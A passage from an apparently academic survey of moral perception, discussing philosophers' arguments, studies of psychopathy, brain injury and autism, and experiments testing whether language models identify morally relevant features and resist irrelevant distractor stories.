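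A beginner can learn to spot pines because pines look alike, but Reiland points out that wrong acts such as burning a cat, cheating on one's wife and corporate fraud have nothing visible in common. This is a visual version of the shapelessness that was a problem for Vera's notebook. Justin McBrayer answers that danger has no single look either, yet people can see that a rattlesnake or a loaded gun is dangerous. His opponents can reply that we see only the gun and already know that guns are dangerous.

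Reiland thinks hearing the meaning of words is a better comparison. "Ophthalmologist" and "eye doctor" sound nothing alike, but an English speaker immediately takes the same meaning from both. If she literally hears the meaning, which Reiland doubts, her knowledge of English must change how the words sound to her. Likewise, if Norma literally sees that the act is wrong, her empathy or her judgement must change how the burning looks to her. Philosophers call this kind of effect cognitive penetration.

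He then argues that such a change would serve no purpose. Norma sees the burning and feels for the cat, the act strikes her as wrong, and she comes to believe that it is wrong. That sequence already explains both her belief and how the scene feels to her, so supposing that her feeling also altered her visual experience would explain nothing more. An argument from simplicity can't prove that her visual experience stays the same, since minds may do things that serve no purpose. But Werner offered the contrast between Norma and Pathos as evidence that it changes, and Reiland has explained the contrast without any such change.

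### The physicist's proton

Väyrynen's argument is similar, but it relies on his view that moral experience comes from habitual, unnoticed inference. To show how such an inference can seem like perception, he imagines Marie, a trained physicist who no longer has to reason from the vapour trail to the proton. It just strikes her that a proton has gone by. She is quick and reliable and may feel quite certain, but we needn't conclude that her visual experience presents protons. Väyrynen thinks Norma is like Marie, except that she relies on a belief that causing pointless suffering is wrong, where Marie relies on physics. That belief has also helped shape Norma's emotions, so her horror and her verdict arrive together and seem like one experience.

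Väyrynen's explanation also covers cases that people do not witness. People react in much the same way to a photograph of a child living on the street, a crime they imagine and a crime they hear described. Most readers of Harman's example condemn the hoodlums at once without having seen the cat. A defender of contentful moral perception has to say that people use one ability when they witness a wrong and another when they only think about it, whereas Väyrynen needs only one ability for both.

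The way people check their moral reactions also fits his account. A traveller who suspects that a barn is only a painted front can walk round the back. Someone who suspects that he condemned an act too quickly usually tries to imagine it from another point of view, or asks himself whether he has missed a relevant fact, instead of looking harder at it. A closer look does sometimes help, as when the burning cat turns out to be a toy, but then it corrects a nonmoral belief about what is on fire.

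Moral reactions resemble optical illusions in that they can persist when we believe otherwise. Two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal, and a utilitarian who has convinced himself that burning the cat will do more good than harm may be unable to shake the impression that it is wrong. Väyrynen replies that habits of thought and emotions can persist in the same way. A man may still feel disgust when he sees two men kissing, long after he has decided that nothing is wrong with it.

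### Would seeing it help us to know it?

Even if Reiland and Väyrynen are mistaken and Norma does see the wrongness, David Faraci, in *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, doubts that this would help explain how she knows the act is wrong. He asks us to imagine a convincing fake, with an animatronic cat and holographic flames. Norma would surely experience the fake as wrong too. So her experience of wrongness depends on plainer features, such as the flames and the screaming, and it is reliable only if those features go with wrongness.

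Faraci had argued in 2015 that Norma must already know about this connection, and that she can't have learned it by perception alone. People can learn by perception that a certain smell means rain, because they can experience each separately and notice that rain follows the smell. To learn in this way that burning cats is wrong, Norma would have to experience the wrongness independently of the burning. But any experience of wrongness depends on some plainer feature, such as suffering, and she would then need to know that suffering goes with wrongness. Eventually she has to rely on something she didn't learn by perception.

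Werner answered that a perceiver needn't know about such connections. He can tell a piano from a guitar by ear without being able to say which qualities of the sound distinguish them. Norma's perceptual system might similarly go from flames and screams to wrongness without her having any belief about how they are connected. Faraci accepts this but thinks someone still has to explain why her perceptual system gets it right. The explanation is fairly easy for chairs. We learn the concept of a chair by trying it out on chair-like things and having our mistakes corrected, and we may need only to apply that concept consistently to identify chairs reliably. The explanation would be as easy for wrongness if "wrong" meant something like "causing needless suffering", but few philosophers think it does.

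Suppose a woman got her belief that burning cats is wrong from her culture, and that a belief acquired this way isn't knowledge. Faraci argues that she would be no better placed to know that it is wrong if her culture had instead trained her perceptual system, so that she experienced the burning as wrong without relying on any such belief.

He argues that if something explains why our moral reactions are reliable, it won't be the fact that they are perceptions. He isn't arguing that we have no moral knowledge. This matters for McDowell, because the word "perception" seems to imply a contact with the facts that mere opinion lacks. Blackburn's bully, who "just sees" that a newcomer is a fit target, may have an experience as vivid and immediate as Norma's. To know which to trust, we have to ask how each learned to see things that way.

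### Perception with help from feeling

In *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?* (2025), Sarah McGrath proposes a compromise. Someone in a car park sees a frustrated parent hit a child and thinks "that was cruel". McGrath allows that the person may see only the parent, the blow and the child, and that cruelty may first come in with the judgement. But she thinks feeling helps perception to produce that judgement, first by drawing the person's attention to what is amiss, and then by making it easier to move from seeing the blow to thinking it was cruel. McGrath calls this whole process a moral experience.

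She cites evidence that feeling starts to direct attention very early. Children as young as fifteen months show surprise, and look longer, when people behave in ways that are "off". She thinks that moral education trains and extends this reaction. The evidence is weak, because babies also look longer at a ball that seems to float in mid-air, and nobody interprets that as disapproval.

You can learn that a pretzel is salty by looking at it, but tasting it gives you privileged access to its saltiness. McGrath suggests that feeling gives people the same kind of access to what matters morally. Her example is Maria von Herbert, who had studied Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy closely and wrote to him that she felt a vast emptiness inside her and that nothing attracted her. McGrath asks us to suppose that Maria understood what morality requires and why, and compares her with Mary, the colour scientist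 in the black-and-white room. McGrath thinks Maria's emptiness is partly a failure of knowledge, because what matters no longer engages her attention or prompts her to judge.

Little's detached knower was in a similar condition, and Little denied that he had moral knowledge. McGrath is more cautious and holds that feeling assists moral judgement but isn't essential to it. Hutton had argued in *Moral Experience* (2022) that moral experiences are emotions, partly because a book about slavery can horrify a reader into changing her mind, although she sees only print. McGrath answers that a reader of *The Scarlet Letter* can learn that Hester is wearing a scarlet letter without seeing anything red, and that nothing follows from this about what experiences of colour are. Since people can reach the same belief by different routes, Pathos could know that the hoodlums were doing wrong, much as someone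 could know that a pretzel was salty without tasting it.

The comparison with taste may even overstate the role of feeling. Saltiness is a matter of how things taste to us, but the blow in the car park seems to be cruel because of what it does to the child, and the onlooker's horror is a response to that. McDowell would resist this contrast, since he compares values with colours.

### Would it take virtue?

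None of these accounts requires much of Norma. Werner thinks she needs empathy, and Väyrynen thinks she needs the right moral beliefs and enough practice in using them. Harman required even less, since he thought that anyone who holds a moral view, consciously or not, can perceive rightness and wrongness. On his view, Pathos might see the wrongness too if he had learned his rule well enough.

A boy at the edge of the group, who brought the petrol, might feel sick as he watches and laugh because he is afraid of the others. He would have the empathy that Pathos lacks, so if Norma perceives the wrongness, he presumably does too. McDowell would say that fear has clouded the boy's view, but the argument from contrast doesn't support this, because the scene may feel as terrible to him as it does to Norma.

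Literal perception of wrongness wouldn't by itself establish the identity claim, on which to see that a fact calls for action is already to be moved by it. Werner asks why the sight of the burning cat should make a decent person try to step in. A Humean would have to say that a desire enters the experience, and only after the perceptual system has registered the wrongness. Werner explores a simpler explanation, based on Heather Logue's view that some properties directly shape our experience of them, while in other cases the character of the experience comes mostly from us. If wrongness were a property of the first kind, perceiving it might make Norma aware of its force as a reason, and she would need no further desire to explain her urge to step in. But Werner considers this only a fairly weak reason to think that wrongness is such a property, because other explanations remain available.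 The boy's case doesn't refute the idea, since a defender can say that the wrongness moves him but his fear moves him more.

Virtue may matter more for perceiving wrongness reliably. The man who can't help feeling disgust at two men kissing has all the ordinary emotional capacities. If experience can present acts as wrong, his may present a harmless act that way. McGrath accepts that moral experience could mislead people systematically, and suggests that this helps explain why some moral disagreements are so hard to resolve. So ordinary emotional capacities would be enough to perceive the wrongness in Harman's case, but perceiving wrongness reliably in many kinds of case would also require well-trained emotions. Aristotle counted these as part of virtue, though a person can have them and still struggle with himself, as the husband at the accident did.

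Judging the act wrong, as opposed to perceiving its wrongness, may not require even empathy. Werner allows that Pathos, an invented character, could learn to call the burning wrong. Whether real people with impaired empathy, including some with psychopathy, judge such acts as other people do is a question for psychologists.

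## Psychopathy and brain injury: moral judgement without concern

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness and a lack of remorse with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually assess it with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist. An interviewer who has read the person's file scores them from 0 to 2 on each of twenty items, and a total of 30 or more generally counts as psychopathy. People who score that high are the nearest real counterparts of Pathos, who felt nothing for the burning cat, although the checklist also covers traits, such as irresponsibility, that have less to do with feeling. They usually know which acts other people condemn. Quigley quotes the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl, who said that every psychopath he had met could tell right from wrong, "at least verbally".

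### Hitting a child and talking in class

Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel designed the best-known test of this ability for preschool children in 1978. The tester might describe a pupil who hits another, and then one who eats his snack standing up when the rule is to sit. She asks whether each pupil did something wrong, how bad it was, why, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. From about the age of three, children say that the teacher's permission would make it all right to eat standing up but not to hit someone. They explain that hitting hurts, while standing up only breaks a rule. Psychologists call hitting a moral wrong and standing up a breach of convention.

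James Blair, a British psychologist, expected people with psychopathy to find this distinction difficult. In his account of the neurobiological basis of psychopathy, when a child hits another child, the other's distress is unpleasant to her, and this punishment teaches her that hitting is bad. If other people's distress didn't bother her, she would have only the rule against hitting to go on.

In 1995 Blair tested ten psychopathic prisoners and ten other prisoners with stories that psychologists had written for children. In the four moral stories, a child hit another child, pulled a child's hair and made the victim cry, smashed a piano, or broke a swing. In the four conventional stories, a boy wore a skirt, two children talked in class, a child walked out without permission, or a child turned his back on the teacher. The psychopaths differed from the other prisoners on two of the questions.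 When they explained why an act was wrong, they mentioned rules far more often than anyone's welfare. The teacher's permission also had only slightly more effect on their view of talking in class than on their view of hitting.

If the psychopathic prisoners had simply missed what is special about hitting, we would expect them to say that it was fine with the teacher's permission. Instead they said that talking in class was wrong even with permission. Blair's explanation was that prisoners who hoped for early release wanted to look law-abiding. Levy (2013) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that others take the same answers as a sign that psychopaths regard every norm as a moral one. Blair's explanation fits the prisoners' verdicts better than their reasons, because mentioning the child who cried would not have made a prisoner look less reformed. Blair and his colleagues found much the same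 pattern in a second study, with twenty psychopaths and twenty other prisoners, but both studies were small.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and compared them with healthy people outside prison. They asked everyone to sort sixteen acts and told them that exactly eight were moral wrongs, so that prisoners couldn't improve their image by condemning everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts, but their IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

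Levy thinks the prisoners were answering different questions in the two studies. Blair asked them for their own verdicts, while the later study asked which acts society would consider wrong if there were no rule against them. A prisoner could answer the second question without having any view of his own, just as Vera could predict what the villagers would call cruel. The later study's instructions also made the task easier by giving the number of moral wrongs, so anyone who had confidently picked out eight could put the remaining acts in the other group. Levy adds that the prisoners with the most marked emotional deficits did worse, which he expects of people who have no clues left and must rely on their own reactions.

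The two results are compatible. Psychopathic prisoners can mostly tell how other people classify an act, but they are less likely to mention the victim when asked why it is wrong. Quigley objects that prisoners in the later study were asked whether harm was present instead of first being allowed to give their own reasons, so the study can't show whether Blair was right about the reasons they give.

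Neither study tests moral understanding as a whole, because the features the task uses to identify moral wrongs don't always occur together. Levy says that pinching someone hurts but is plausibly less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour. Boxers can also give up their right not to be punched, though punching people is usually a moral matter.

### Small differences in judgement

Results from other tests are just as mixed. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Many used dilemmas such as whether to push a heavy man off a bridge to stop a train that would otherwise kill five people. Others asked people to rank the reasons that bear on a hard choice, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. The correlation between psychopathy and the answers the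 researchers counted as abnormal was only 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about two per cent of the variation. In the unpublished studies the correlation was close to zero.

About nine in ten of these participants were students or members of the public, most of whom had filled in a questionnaire about their own personality, so the average is weak evidence about men like those in Blair's study. The average also depends on what counts as abnormal. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to push the man as a sign of a deficit, whereas a utilitarian would call it the correct answer. But people with psychopathic traits don't seem to give that answer out of concern for the five. In *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people, psychopathy was associated with weaker sensitivity to moral norms.

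Differences are clearer when a question is about what happens to a victim. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 male offenders how far they supported various moral values. The men with higher psychopathy scores cared less about preventing harm and about fairness, but no less about authority, loyalty or purity. Elise Cardinale and Abigail Marsh argue in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles and miss judgements about causing distress. In their studies, people with more psychopathic traits had nearly normal views about injuring people but were more tolerant of frightening them.

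Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found a similarly specific difference between 20 psychopathic criminals and 25 non-psychopathic ones. The psychopaths were more willing to call harmful accidents permissible. Suppose a woman sweetens a friend's coffee from a jar labelled sugar, not knowing that it contains poison, and the friend dies. Many people feel that she did something at least slightly wrong, apparently because the death troubles them. Someone who is unmoved by the death will find it easier to excuse her.

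On reflection, most people would probably agree with the psychopaths about the sugar, since the woman had no way of knowing. In this case a lack of feeling may even remove a bias. But the psychopaths' leniency suggests that the friend's death mattered less to them, and the same indifference would lead them to judge wrongly if, say, the woman had been careless.

### Are their judgements borrowed?

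These findings bear mainly on the concept claim, that a person who doesn't care can't understand moral concepts for himself. Its defenders don't expect psychopaths to fail every test, because someone who has learned what other people condemn can repeat it. As *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) points out, a psychopath might pick out the acts that society rates as wrong but use "wrong" only in R. M. Hare's inverted-commas sense.

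Defenders of this reply usually rely on motivational internalism, so it has little force against externalists. Levy's version doesn't depend on internalism. He thinks psychopaths don't believe, in the most ordinary sense of "believe", that hurting people is wrong, and have only learned when other people say it is. He predicts that if a psychopath had nothing to gain by making a good impression, and someone asked him in the right way, he would deny that some of these rules applied to him.

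Some evidence about this comes from people with psychopathic traits who aren't in prison. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an online study that asked some people whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathic traits go with differences in both answers. If so, Levy is right that these people's own standards differ from those they attribute to society, but their picture of society's standards may also be slightly off. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues asked 102 students about sacrificing someone in an emergency. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. They may have been repeating the accepted verdict, or they may have agreed with it and not cared.

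Robert Hare quotes a rapist who had trouble feeling for his victims. The man knew they were frightened but said he didn't really understand it, because he had been frightened himself and hadn't found it unpleasant. He could recognise fear, but he seems to have missed why the women's fear was a reason against what he did. That fits the comparison between "cruel" and "painful", since someone who had never minded any feeling of his own would be poorly placed to understand why other people's feelings matter. But rapists have reasons to make excuses, and a Humean could say that the man understood well enough and didn't care.

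Heidi Maibom objects that an unusual understanding of morality is still an understanding. A woman who thinks it is wrong to hurt people only because God forbids it may be mistaken about the reason, but if she hurt someone, nobody would excuse her on the ground that she didn't know it was wrong. The psychopaths in Blair's study who said that hitting was against the rules might be in the same position. Quigley replies that they missed something obvious to children in many cultures, that the rule exists for the victim's sake. He thinks they may therefore have trouble seeing when someone's welfare should override a rule. For example, a pupil who knows why the class has to keep quiet will shout if the girl next to him stops breathing. Someone who knows only that talking is forbidden might hesitate, unless he had also learned the exceptions. Such a case would test borrowed understanding better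 than asking whether hitting is wrong, but Blair's stories didn't include one.

Age may make borrowing harder to detect. Juvenile offenders show a wider range of abnormal moral attitudes than adults with psychopathic traits do. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?* suggests that offenders' moral reasoning may mature or that they may get better at presenting themselves. A test that records only verdicts can't distinguish someone who has come to understand morality from someone who has learned what interviewers like to hear.

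### Elliot after his operation

Psychopathy usually begins early in life, so it is hard to know what a psychopath understood before his feelings were impaired. Some people with brain injuries are more informative, because they grew up with ordinary feelings and lost some of them as adults. The injury is usually to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies at the front of the brain above the eye sockets. The neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had a good job and a family before surgeons removed a tumour from this area, along with the tissue it had damaged. Afterwards he was as intelligent as before and his memory was sound, but he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some papers. He lost his job, put his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt and divorced twice, and he told the story as calmly as if it had happened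 to someone else.

In tests published in 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio asked Elliot, a patient with brain damage, what people should do in difficult social situations and why. He did as well as healthy adults, and his moral reasoning was mature. After listing many sensible options for one problem, he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio thought Elliot's view of his choices was "hopelessly flat" because no feeling marked some options as better than others.

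Damasio and his colleagues had also shown such patients disturbing pictures while measuring how much the patients sweated, a common sign of emotion. Healthy people sweat more when they see such pictures, but the patients didn't when they simply looked. One said that he knew the pictures ought to disturb him, but that they didn't.

The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that these patients are real counterexamples to motivational internalism. They say that people ought to do certain things and give good reasons, yet they seem to have no matching motivation. The inverted-commas reply is less plausible for them than for psychopaths. Elliot had used words such as "wrong" in the ordinary way for over thirty years before the operation, which left his vocabulary and general knowledge intact. It would be strange if the operation had changed the meaning of his moral words but not of any others.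 An internalist can fall back on Michael Smith's qualified version and count Elliot as irrational, but Roskies thinks this version is too weak to be interesting.

Her argument works only if the patients make sincere moral judgements and have no motivation to act on them, and both points are open to doubt. The absence of a sweat response doesn't show that a person has no motive, since many people do their duty without sweating. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine objected in 2008 that the tests asked patients what someone should do in an imaginary case. The tests didn't show that a patient in a real situation judges "I ought to do this now" and then feels no inclination to do it, and he may never reach that judgement. Elliot's troubles fit their objection. He had difficulty with decisions of every kind, including how to sort his papers, so he may have failed to judge what he ought to do, rather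 than judged it and not cared.

The patients' judgements aren't entirely normal either. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues found that six patients with this damage were more willing than other people to approve of killing one person with their own hands to save several. In 2010 Young and others found that nine such patients were unusually lenient about failed attempts to kill someone, which suggests that their reactions depended heavily on whether anyone had come to harm. This leniency is almost the reverse of that found in psychopathy, which concerned accidents.

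Elliot is a more interesting case than the depressed nurse for the identity claim, which holds that seeing a fact as salient already is being moved by it. He could describe the considerations but couldn't say which of them settled the matter, so perhaps nothing was salient to him in McDowell's sense. The identity claim would lead us to expect this of someone whose feelings no longer respond to what he sees. But the patients in the 2007 study had no difficulty choosing between killing one person and letting several die, so the loss of feeling doesn't always leave people undecided. And a Humean can explain Elliot's indecision equally well, by saying that he had no desire strong enough to settle the question.

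The brain injury cases also bear on the concept claim. As Zagzebski's account would predict, Elliot could still reason about morality after he lost his feelings, because he could draw on what he had felt before. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were sixteen months old. Both lied and stole, showed little remorse, and reasoned about moral dilemmas much as young children do, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. This is some evidence that people need feelings to acquire moral concepts but can keep the concepts without them. It comes from only two people, though, and an early brain injury could also prevent a child from learning rules in other ways.

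### Autism

Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others feel from their faces or tone of voice, but Kennett pointed out in 2002 that they often care a great deal about acting rightly. A man may not realise that his joke has hurt a colleague, but be dismayed when she tells him and anxious not to do it again. Some psychopaths, by contrast, read people well enough to manipulate them. Kennett concluded that moral concern doesn't depend on empathy. She thought it rested on a concern to act for good reasons, as Kant held, and that psychopaths lack this concern.

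Some of Blair's work supports her. In 1996 he found that autistic children could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, including those who failed standard tests of understanding other people's beliefs. But in 1999 he found that autistic children's skin reacted to pictures of people in distress much as other children's did. If these children are upset by someone's distress once they are aware of it, they have the feeling that Blair thinks moral learning requires, and only have trouble recognising when someone is distressed. Victoria McGeer also traces autistic people's moral concern to feeling, though she emphasises a strong need for things to be in order. Autistic researchers have questioned the idea that autistic people lack empathy. Damian Milton argued in 2012 that the misunderstanding is mutual, because people who aren't autistic are also bad at reading autistic people.

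Autism therefore shows that a person can care about others without being good at reading their feelings. It isn't an example of moral judgement without caring, so it doesn't affect the concept claim. But it does suggest that concern can improve attention only so far. The man with the joke cared about his colleague but didn't notice that he had hurt her, though he knew exactly what to do once she told him.

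### Who notices?

The prisoners in Blair's study were told that a child was crying, so they didn't have to notice it themselves. In almost every test described so far, the question likewise describes the victim and what happened to her, and the participant only has to judge it. Many tests of language models share this limit. *Unfair offers, unfair offenders?* adds that moral judgements in the laboratory are detached, because the situation is hypothetical and the person has nothing at stake. John, who didn't register that the woman on the train was uncomfortable, would have passed all these tests. They provide little evidence about the attention claim, which concerns what people notice when nobody has told them what to look for.

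John Darley and Daniel Batson came closer to testing this in 1973. They sent forty theology students, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered him help, compared with 10 per cent of those who were late. In interviews afterwards, all of them remembered him as someone who might have needed help, but many apparently hadn't realised this when they passed him. So people who presumably cared about others more than most could miss a need in plain view because they were late, though some may have recognised the need and put the appointment first. The study compared hurried students with unhurried ones, so it can't show whether a callous man would have missed the need more often.

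Experiments on psychopathy provide that comparison, though with much simpler things to notice. Mark Dadds and colleagues reported in 2006 that boys with psychopathic traits were worse than other boys at recognising fear in photographs of faces. When the researchers told them to look at the eyes, the difference disappeared. This is good evidence for the attention claim, and also for Little's point that the role of caring is contingent, since a simple instruction made up for the boys' lack of concern. But the inattention may be part of what causes the lack of concern, since a child who rarely looks at people's eyes misses much of what they feel.

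Harma Meffert and colleagues found something similar in adults in a 2013 brain-imaging study. Eighteen psychopathic offenders watched film clips of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. Brain regions that are active when people have such experiences themselves responded less in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the clips were feeling, most of the difference went away. The offenders seem to have had an ability that they didn't use unless asked.

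A problem with attention may explain how psychopaths can do fairly well on tests of moral judgement and behave badly afterwards. The psychologist J. P. Newman thinks that psychopathy involves such a problem. According to Quigley, Newman's theory is that a psychopath who is pursuing a goal fails to shift his attention to anything else, and so is less likely to appreciate the consequences of what he is doing. A test question about a crying child directs his attention to the child, but he might walk past her if he were looking for somewhere to sell a stolen bicycle. Newman's theory is compatible with Blair's, since a man who isn't troubled by distress has little to draw his attention away from his goal.

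People who lack concern for others can still notice some of what matters. In 2013 Angela Book and colleagues showed 47 prisoners in a Canadian maximum-security prison short films of people walking, and asked how easy a victim each would make. Some of the walkers had previously been victims of violence. Prisoners who scored higher on the emotional and interpersonal side of psychopathy were better at picking these people out, and more likely to say that they had judged by the person's walk. A man looking for a victim who notices that a woman is favouring one leg has noticed the same fact that would lead Ines to offer her an arm.

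## Language models: finding what matters in a case

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions helpfully. Psychopathic prisoners have interests and some feelings, but nobody knows whether a language model feels anything or cares about anyone. A model that reliably picked out what matters in a case might therefore be the clearest example yet of moral discernment without concern.

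A model learns moral words roughly as Vera did when she studied the villagers, from a record of how other people use them. Her notebook contained only acts and verdicts, but a model's training text also includes novels, letters and quarrels in which people explain what they minded about an act. The model is therefore more like Vera after she started asking questions, though it has never met the people it learned from.

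### One case written twice

Blair's stories told the prisoners that a child was crying. Most moral tests for language models also point out what matters, which Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) call pre-highlighting in *Discerning What Matters*. There are endlessly many ways to describe a real situation, and the test writer chooses one. She usually leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather. She picks words like "steal", "lie" or "save" that show what is at stake, and she ends by asking which of two things somebody should do. Readers also expect a story to include only what is relevant, so they can treat every remaining detail as a clue.

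Here is a case written in the usual way. Dana works in a care home and discovers that her friend and colleague Liam is stealing from a confused elderly resident. Should she report him, or stay silent to save their friendship?

Here is the same afternoon, described without pointing out which details matter. Dana's shift at the care home began at two. It was raining, and somebody had moved the piano into the dining room. Mr Osei in room 9 asked her what day it was, and asked again a few minutes later. Dana's friend Liam came in with a wet umbrella and a bag of shopping. He put a carton of milk and Mr Osei's bank card on the table, and two twenty-pound notes in his own coat. Mr Osei thanked him for the milk. Liam offered Dana a lift home on Friday. What should Dana do?

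In the first version, the reader has nothing to find. In the second, she has to connect the bank card, the banknotes and the repeated question, and disregard the piano. She should also notice how little she knows, since Liam may have lent Mr Osei forty pounds last week. Even this version helps her a little, because she will suspect that a storyteller mentions banknotes for a reason.

### Two experiments with six models

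Kilov and colleagues tested six models on both kinds of story: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. For each story, a model had to list up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, and explain why each mattered. It then had to recommend what the character should do and list further information that would help.

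The first experiment used twelve stories from earlier research, including the puzzle of whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife. Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each story. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs. The wording of the questions did not reveal which answers came from a model, since it called both authors "participants". On average, nearly three-quarters of the people agreed about which answer in a pair was better.

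Four of the six models beat the human answers at finding the relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest lead, scoring 0.33 on the researchers' scale, which means its answer would beat the human one about 58 times in 100. Claude had the smallest significant lead, at about 53 wins in 100. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

The second experiment used twelve new stories based on an unpublished collection of everyday narratives. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite thirty of the narratives to remove loaded language, and an independent moral philosopher chose the best twelve. In one, Ethan volunteers for a cat rescue and visits a home to see whether it would suit a cat. The day is warm and a train goes by. Boxes and bags cover the floor. The three children are thin, have holes in their clothes, and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home won't do for a cat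 and tells his boss what he saw. She tells him not to mention it to anyone else. The question is what, if anything, he should do now. A good answer would focus on the children and consider that they may be poor rather than neglected.

This time no model was significantly better than people at finding the relevant features, and three were worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers would beat the human ones about 41 times in 100, Gemini's about 45 and DeepSeek's about 47. Claude and Gemini were also worse at judging how important the features were. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than people at saying what else one would need to know.

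The researchers conclude that ordinary tests may greatly overestimate models' moral ability, because the test stories already single out what matters. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The second set of stories was new as well as untidy, so no model could have seen them in training, whereas all the models had probably seen the Heinz story many times. Different people wrote the human answers, and most of the judges lived in Britain instead of North America. GPT-4o, one of the three models that didn't fall behind, had rewritten the stories itself, which may have made it easier for it to find what mattered in them.

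The judges' preferences are also an imperfect measure of who found the right features. Twelve professional moral philosophers answered the second set of stories, and the judges didn't rate them significantly above the members of the public. Moral philosophers may be no better than other people at seeing what matters, or the judges may have been unable to tell that they were. Kilov and colleagues accept that differences in style may have swayed the judges, and a judge who preferred plain writing could have given a model's answer a lower rating because of how it was written.

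Three of the six models gave answers to untidy stories that were about as good as the best human ones, and the other three weren't far behind, so the results don't show that models can't find what matters. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

Even in the second experiment, the models were told that something in the story mattered morally, since the instructions mentioned questions about its moral aspects and asked for morally relevant features. John, who didn't register the tired woman on the subway train, would probably have named her at once if someone had asked him which passenger needed a seat. The boys with psychopathic traits in Dadds's study likewise only needed someone to tell them where to look. So the experiment tests whether a model can find what matters when asked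 to, and provides little evidence about whether it would notice unasked. To test that, a researcher could give a model the unhighlighted story about Dana, ask it only to correct the spelling or turn it into a shift report, and see whether it mentions the forty pounds, as a colleague with some concern for Mr Osei would.

### A bad smell at the station

A person can notice the relevant facts in a case and still be influenced by irrelevant ones. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether putting a short story or a picture before a moral question changes a model's answer. It uses thirty stories and thirty pictures, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. In one pleasant story, you make a sandwich and read the newspaper. In an unpleasant one, you are waiting at a station when a drunk man who smells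 of urine grips your sleeve. The moral question that follows begins with "Later" and is about something else.

One set of questions had 687 clear cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. In each case, the model had to choose between two actions, one of which broke a common moral rule. The table shows how likely each model was to choose the action that kept the rule, as a percentage. The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models are small, while GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, is presumably much larger.

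| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

The unpleasant stories had the worst effect on all four models, but the effect was large in only two. Llama fell by about thirty points, and about two-thirds of that fall had nothing to do with unpleasantness, because the model also fell by about twenty points on average with the neutral stories. Any extra text before the question seems to have disrupted Llama's answers. GPT-4.1 lost one point. In 680 harder cases, where either action broke some rule, no model lost more than about five points, and pictures changed the answers by less than two points.

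The stories also affected how models judged other people. When asked whether ordinary actions were wrong, Qwen gave "It's wrong" a probability of 12 per cent without a story and 33 per cent after an unpleasant one. GPT-4.1 also became slightly more disapproving, but neutral stories had a bigger effect on it than unpleasant ones. On 250 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, Qwen's probability of blaming the poster fell from 49 per cent to 12 per cent after an unpleasant story, and to 22 per cent after a neutral one. Unpleasant stories therefore made Qwen harsher in one test and more lenient in the other, which suggests that their effect is less consistent than that of a bad mood.

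Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to them. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The researchers found Qwen reasoning that someone who had just dealt with a dirty roommate might be in a bad mood and act accordingly. This would make sense if the task were to predict what the person in the story will do. The wording invites that reading, since the story is about "you" and the question is which action "you" would take. The study may therefore have partly measured confusion between what people do and what they should do.

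Shaw and colleagues suggest that training could cause the same confusion. If stories often use a person's terrible day to excuse what they did next, a model trained to produce likely text will tend to reproduce the excuse. Vera faced a similar problem when she tried to match her neighbours, who might be wrong.

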